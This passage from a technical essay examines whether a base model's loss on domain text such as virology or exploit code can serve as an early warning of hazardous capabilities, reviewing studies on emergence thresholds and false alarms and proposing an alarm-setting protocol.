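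Chen and colleagues give a clearer case of loss and ability moving apart. They define a quantity called coverage, which concerns the good responses that a model has nearly ruled out. For best-of-N sampling, it is the proportion of responses in the data to which the model assigns less than 1/N of their true probability, so a lower value is better:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

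Here π is the true probability of response y to prompt x, and π̂ is the model's. Loss depends on the average logarithm of the same ratio, so a model can lower its loss by predicting routine responses better even as its predictions of rare but important ones get worse. Chen and colleagues trained models on a synthetic reasoning task about graphs. The gap between the models' predictions and the true probabilities shrank steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the smallest gap, which is also the one with the lowest loss, gave worse best-of-N results than the one chosen by a method designed around coverage.

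### What base-model loss indicates about the finished model

People who favour loss as a warning can reply to most of this, with good reason, that post-training may only bring out what pretraining put in. Domain loss on the base model would then still indicate how dangerous the finished model could become. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, calls this the elicitation theory, according to which base models determine "the vast majority of the potential of a final model".

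Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took chess models of four sizes at several stages of pretraining, for 36 combinations, and gave them all the same kind of post-training. The rank correlation between a model's loss on held-out human games and its puzzle score after reinforcement learning was −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning they considered and −0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted the scores *before* reinforcement learning less closely. It was therefore a better guide to what training could eventually bring out than to what the model could do at the start, as an early warning should be. The −0.99 probably relies on some extrapolation, because they read each score from a fitted line at a common amount of compute that smaller runs may not have reached.

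They summarise the results in a formula for the puzzle score R:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

- f(L) is the score that a base model with loss L reaches after a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C_ref.
- g(N,T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. It depends on the model's size N and, more strongly, on its number of pretraining tokens T.
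- C is the compute that the developer actually spends on reinforcement learning.

A base model with a lower loss starts with a higher score, and longer pretraining also makes it improve faster. But the base model's loss does not depend on C, the amount of reinforcement learning. If one of two copies of a base model gets ten times as much reinforcement learning as the other, its score is higher by g, even though the copies had identical losses. This gap matters more as compute budgets grow. In the runs with the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total increased. The formula is a local fit, and it would overstate the gains of a model already near its ceiling.

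The pattern also held in a small test outside chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on a mixture that was 70 per cent mathematical web text, then gave 14 of its checkpoints the same post-training. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again tended to have higher mathematics scores after reinforcement learning. Neither experiment compared domain loss with general loss. The chess training data was all chess, and the data mixture stayed essentially fixed in both experiments. Under those conditions, we would expect from loss-to-loss laws that general loss would predict the scores about as well.

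Other tests give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Yuan and colleagues that found a link between base-model loss and mathematical reasoning after fine-tuning, but only among Llama models. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues in which held-out loss predicted the results of reinforcement learning much better than the score after supervised fine-tuning did. Higher scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes went with *worse* final models. Kang and colleagues also found that the success rate over many attempts was a strong predictor, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* likewise found that a base model's success over many attempts predicted its success after reinforcement learning. Success rate may be the more natural measure for cyber, where many attempts are easy to check, but loss would still be informative while a model fails every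 attempt and its success rate is not.

The main counterexample to the elicitation theory comes from Springer and colleagues, who instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving with more training, but after tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to later changes. The result weakens the theory but does not overturn it, because the drops were small and did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. For early warning, the error is also in the safer direction, since loss would overstate the tuned model's ability.

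The larger problem is that post-training recipes vary. All the models in the chess tests had the same recipe, but the 18 reasoning models that Patel and colleagues ranked had six among them, and general loss ranked them poorly. Base-model loss is therefore likely to be most useful to a developer who tracks successive models under a stable recipe and records the compute used for reinforcement learning with each loss measurement. An outside evaluator who compares companies has neither a stable recipe nor those compute records.

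A trial run of post-training may be a better guide than any measurement of the base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared eighteen post-training runs on two base models. Independent runs on the same base model improved on many of the same problems, and these problems differed between the two base models, which supports the view that the base model determines much of the outcome. But checkpoints from existing runs predicted the gains on individual problems better than signals available beforehand. For a hazardous ability, a trial run would mean deliberately training a model to have that ability, under tight security. Scoring a base model on held-out text avoids this, which is a reason to keep doing it even though it misses so much.

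## Setting a warning level from a loss reading

A developer who measures each new base model's loss on virology text gets a series of readings, such as 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66 bits per byte, and has to decide in advance which reading should trigger a warning. The decision depends on how loss relates to success on hazardous tasks, and on how much time people need to respond before a model becomes dangerous.

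### From a loss to an expected score

Sun and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to relate loss to scores, following Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*:

$$f(L) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\exp(\alpha(L-\beta))}.$$

- L is the domain loss and f(L) is the predicted score, where 1 is perfect.
- γ (gamma) is the score that guessing would earn.
- β (beta) is the midpoint, the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect.
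- α (alpha) sets how steeply the score climbs around the midpoint.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason to expect a model's chance of answering a question correctly to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. If the model must get T tokens right, and its loss is L nats per token, its chance of success is roughly exp(−TL). The loss L falls as a power of compute, which produces the S shape.

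Suppose an invented test has five answer options, so that γ is 0.2, and that α is 40 and β is 0.60 bits per byte. Suppose also that domain loss falls by 0.02 each time training compute doubles.

| Domain loss | Predicted score | Doublings of compute before the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 5 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 2.5 past it |

An alarm set at a loss of 0.65 goes off 2.5 doublings of compute before the midpoint. If a training run reached the midpoint, a loss of 0.60, exactly at its end, the alarm would go off after about 18 per cent of the run's compute.

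An error of 0.02 in β moves the midpoint by one doubling, so the lead shrinks to 1.5 doublings if the true β is 0.62 and grows to 3.5 if it is 0.58. An error of that size is realistic. In Huang and colleagues' coding data, the Llama-1 models' scores rose by about 2 points for each 0.01 fall in Python loss. Predictions from the two losses together typically missed by 4 points, which corresponds to about 0.02 bits per character.

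A steady fall of 0.02 per doubling of compute is a simplification. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving the loss takes about 90 times the compute, or 6.5 doublings, when the irreducible loss is negligible. If the removable part of the loss falls at the same rate, each doubling cuts it by about 10 per cent. A model at 0.65 whose loss is currently falling by 0.02 per doubling would then need 2.7 doublings to reach 0.60 and another 3.8 to reach 0.55. The steady-fall estimate is good enough close to the alarm but becomes less accurate further away.

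The table also shows a weakness in the choice of 0.65. An alarm based on loss is most useful while scores are still indistinguishable from guessing. At 0.65 the expected score is already 0.30, and a direct test of 100 questions would detect the difference from guessing about two times in three, so loss gives little extra warning. At 0.70 the expected score is 0.21, and a direct test would need about 5,000 questions to detect the difference reliably.

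### Scores that stay at chance

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, keeping the data mixture, tokenizer and architecture fixed. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as general loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), every model scored at the level of guessing until its general loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, after which scores began to climb.

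Du and colleagues express this as a threshold η (eta):

$$\text{score above guessing} = \begin{cases} g(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where g(L) rises as loss falls. They also checked whether the flat stretch came from marking each answer simply right or wrong. On the two exams, the probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat as well. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve before the threshold. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that until they passed the threshold.

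The threshold of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning level for hazardous abilities, because it applies only to one tokenizer and a mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese. Du and colleagues say that losses from different training sets are not directly comparable. Leading models also passed chance level on MMLU years ago. The finding that still applies is that scores at chance don't show whether improvement is near.

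### Thresholds that move

Later work suggests that the threshold can differ even between models with the same recipe. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random values from a different seed. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5 per cent of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored near zero and the rest scored 25 per cent or above. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around chance or better.

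The copies also split into two groups on loss, so right-or-wrong marking did not create the split. The loss on the test itself would therefore show which group a run had joined, but only after it had joined. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed no split at 10 per cent, which suggests that luck matters less as models grow. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a similar pattern in the Pythia models with ten random seeds at each size. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten learned to do so, but at different points in training. For a warning level, this means that β is a range of values, and a cautious developer would plan for the high end.

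Some tasks have no usable curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to general validation loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too noisily, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Lourie and colleagues class the sudden jumps as an S-shaped pattern that is hard to extrapolate, and the formula above assumes an S shape.

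Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a mixture called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 web pages when the validation text was C4. When the validation text was computer code, the order flipped. A warning level is therefore valid only for the validation text used to set it. The tasks were ordinary benchmarks and the losses were on general text or code, so the 39 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often domain loss would work. Lourie and colleagues also note that better methods may make such predictions more reliable.

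A close fit to past data does little to ensure an accurate forecast. In Patel and colleagues' forecasts for OLMo-3-7B, all the HellaSwag curves fitted the early checkpoints well, but the forecast from general loss missed the final accuracy by 9.4 points and the one from expert solutions missed it by 0.3.

### Finding β before anyone has crossed it

Models that are still guessing reveal almost nothing about where the midpoint lies. Suppose a developer has scored three models on the invented test, with domain losses of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70. Here are the scores that three different values of β would predict, with α still at 40:

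| Domain loss | β = 0.64 | β = 0.60 | β = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Doublings left from 0.70 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

With 100 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 0.04 in either direction, so the developer could barely tell the first column from the third. Yet the dangerous level is 3 doublings away in one case and 10 in the other. The developer doesn't know α either, which widens the range further. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) cites earlier work that also concluded that nobody can reliably predict how performance on a task will scale without access to models that do better than chance on it.

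A developer whose models trail the leaders can measure domain loss on stronger open base models that already have the ability, and fit the curve with points on both sides of the midpoint. The company with the most capable model has no stronger model to measure. Values of β estimated from other developers' models are also less accurate than they look, because those models had different training data and post-training.

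A developer can also estimate β from easier tasks in the same domain, but *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) shows how this can fail. The researchers tested 19 models on questions that required several steps. Scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. A trend fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted the five strongest models' results on every intermediate step but not on the final one, even though that step was a simple division in some questions. The researchers suspect that errors had accumulated. A developer could similarly get β right for each component of an attack and wrong for the whole attack.

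The third option is to measure loss on the correct answers to the hazardous test. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that this loss stays informative even when accuracy is close to chance. For short answers with only one correct wording, the loss converts directly to a success rate, so there is no need to guess β. A total loss of 4.6 nats on an answer means the model would produce it about 1 per cent of the time. The conversion fails for long tasks with many valid solutions, because a model that is unlikely to write one particular exploit may still be able to write another that works. This option also requires someone to write out the hazardous answers.

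Even a well-founded β may no longer hold if the training data mixture changes. A developer who adds a large amount of virology text, or filters it out, should treat β as unknown until new direct tests confirm it.

### Notice and false alarms

Most studies of loss and ability report correlations but not how much warning an alarm gives or how often false alarms occur. Howe (2026) measured both in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint on very small models. The study tested induction, the ability to continue a sequence correctly because it appeared earlier in the text. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in random seed on an artificial language, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

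Howe compared two alarms. One went off when training loss fell below a level chosen with hindsight to give the best results. The other monitored an internal component that attends to the previous token, which models develop before they can do induction. For both alarms, the rank correlation across runs between when the alarm went off and when the ability appeared was 0.977. But the loss alarm gave a median of 50 steps' notice, while the internal one gave 975. An alarm that detects the ability only as it arrives can therefore have a correlation close to 1.

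The loss alarm may have been late because the artificial language contains repeated passages, so learning induction itself lowers the loss. Similarly, loss on domain text that directly exercises the hazardous skill will fall mostly when the model acquires the skill. Loss on text that exercises the background knowledge behind the skill will fall earlier, but it will also fall in models that never acquire the skill.

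Howe's next experiment shows that the second choice can fail badly. To count false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, for example because their training text contained no repetition. In the first artificial language, the internal alarm never went off in these blocked models. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, and the same alarm went off in all ten blocked models. Requiring both the internal alarm and an early sign of copying behaviour removed the false alarms and still gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

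O'Brien and colleagues' language models, trained without hazardous biology, could serve as blocked models for a virology alarm. The alarm would be useless if it went off as often for them as for the unfiltered models. Even if ten blocked models produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 blocked models without a false alarm, and only small models are cheap enough to train in that number.

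Results from small models may not transfer, either. Howe's first rule forecast that induction would appear a fixed number of steps after the alarm went off. This worked on two new configurations, but halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the interval. A proportional rule, which put the alarm about 84 per cent of the way to the event, held up better. In separate experiments, the alarm tuned most carefully to avoid false alarms under one training recipe gave no warning when the recipe changed. The change disturbed the signals that had prevented false alarms. A developer who tunes a domain-loss alarm on past models should expect it to be least reliable just after a change in training method.

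### A monitoring protocol

Given all this, a developer could still run a useful alarm if its only job is to decide when to do more expensive testing:

1. Before training begins, fix the domain text, a matched control and the old general validation text, and score earlier models on all three.
2. Write down the alarm level, the evidence for β, and who has to act when the alarm goes off.
3. Score the model each time its training compute grows by a set amount, such as 19 per cent (a quarter of a doubling).
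4. Raise the alarm when two readings in a row pass the level, or when domain loss falls clearly below what the old loss-to-loss curve predicts.
5. Respond with direct tests of the hazardous task, including tools, partial credit and, under tight security, a trial run of post-training.
6. Run the direct tests on a fixed schedule as well, because base-model loss misses gains from post-training.
7. Record the outcome of every alarm, refit the curve, and calibrate again after any large change in the data mixture.

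The alarm level follows from the time that people need:

$$L_{\text{alarm}} = \hat\beta + e + s\,(t + d).$$

Here β̂ is the estimated midpoint, e is the likely error in it, s is the fall in loss per doubling of compute, t is the number of doublings that the response takes, and d is the longest delay, in doublings, between passing the alarm level and confirming it. Suppose the response takes two doublings in the invented case. With readings every quarter of a doubling, confirmation takes at most half a doubling, and the alarm level is 0.60 + 0.02 + 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.67. If the developer took readings only every two doublings, d would be 4 and the alarm level would have to be 0.74. More training runs would then set off the alarm without ever coming near 0.60. Frequent readings reduce these false alarms and take little compute, since each reading is one pass over a few million characters.

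Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run tends to have a higher loss than a model whose training was planned to stop at that point. The developer should therefore compare a checkpoint with checkpoints from the same stage of earlier runs, and a finished model with other finished models.

Only the developer can run the whole protocol today, because outsiders rarely have access to closed base models, mid-training checkpoints or records of when the data mixture changed. Even for Llama-1, Du and colleagues had to read the training losses off the figures in Meta's paper because Meta had not published the intermediate checkpoints. An auditor could do better if the developer agreed to run the auditor's text through the base model and return the losses.

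### What frameworks measure

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. A developer using it treats its models as safe from catastrophic misuse while three conditions hold. The models must score below set levels on general benchmarks such as MMLU. They must score well below human experts and leading models on inexpensive tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The developer must also not have trained them specially on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences. If any condition fails, stricter measures take effect, including fuller tests of hazardous abilities.

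The template defines "early warning thresholds" as benchmark scores below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached a hazardous level. It doesn't mention loss on hazardous text. It also asks developers to use scaling laws to forecast how much compute would take a model past the thresholds, which raises the problem of finding β when the scores are still at chance.

Domain loss fits most naturally into the condition on training data. In the template's fuller wording, the developer checks that its models have not had special training on biological data beyond what is typical for a large language model. The developer can check this from its records, but an auditor may not be able to see them, and "typical" is hard to define for a mixture of thousands of sources. Comparing loss on biology text with the value predicted from general loss would make the condition measurable. It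 would also detect a model that had learned a lot of biology from a general archive, even if no one had decided to train it on biology.

Under METR's template, a developer repeats the full evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (two doublings) of the last one tested, and at least every six months. In the invented case, an alarm at 0.65 leaves only 2.5 doublings, so a developer who checked loss only at those evaluations might see the alarm with half a doubling left. With an error of 0.02 in β, the developer might see it too late.

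### Levels already reached

In cyber, an early warning can no longer serve part of its purpose, because OpenAI has already applied both the High level of its framework for severe risks and the Critical level above it. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). The two designations were about seven months apart, so a company that ran full tests only every six months would have had time for one round between them.

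A domain-loss alarm can no longer warn OpenAI that its models are approaching the Critical level in cyber, but it could still help developers whose models are further behind, including those who release their weights. OpenAI can now calibrate the alarm because it has base models from both sides of the level and could measure each one's loss on the same exploit code. The fitted curve would be rough, since post-training probably accounts for much of the difference between the models, but it would include models that have Critical-level cyber ability.

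Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judges that the model has not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Warning of that threshold is harder because no model is known to have crossed it, so β has to come from easier tasks. The virology troubleshooting tests on which models already beat most experts could supply some of those tasks, but a trend fitted to them may not predict the final step from troubleshooting to designing something new.

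For AI research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. No developer seems to have declared that a model has crossed a formal danger threshold in this area. A warning is still needed for the move from carrying out defined tasks to choosing and running whole projects, but loss on published papers may not reveal that move.
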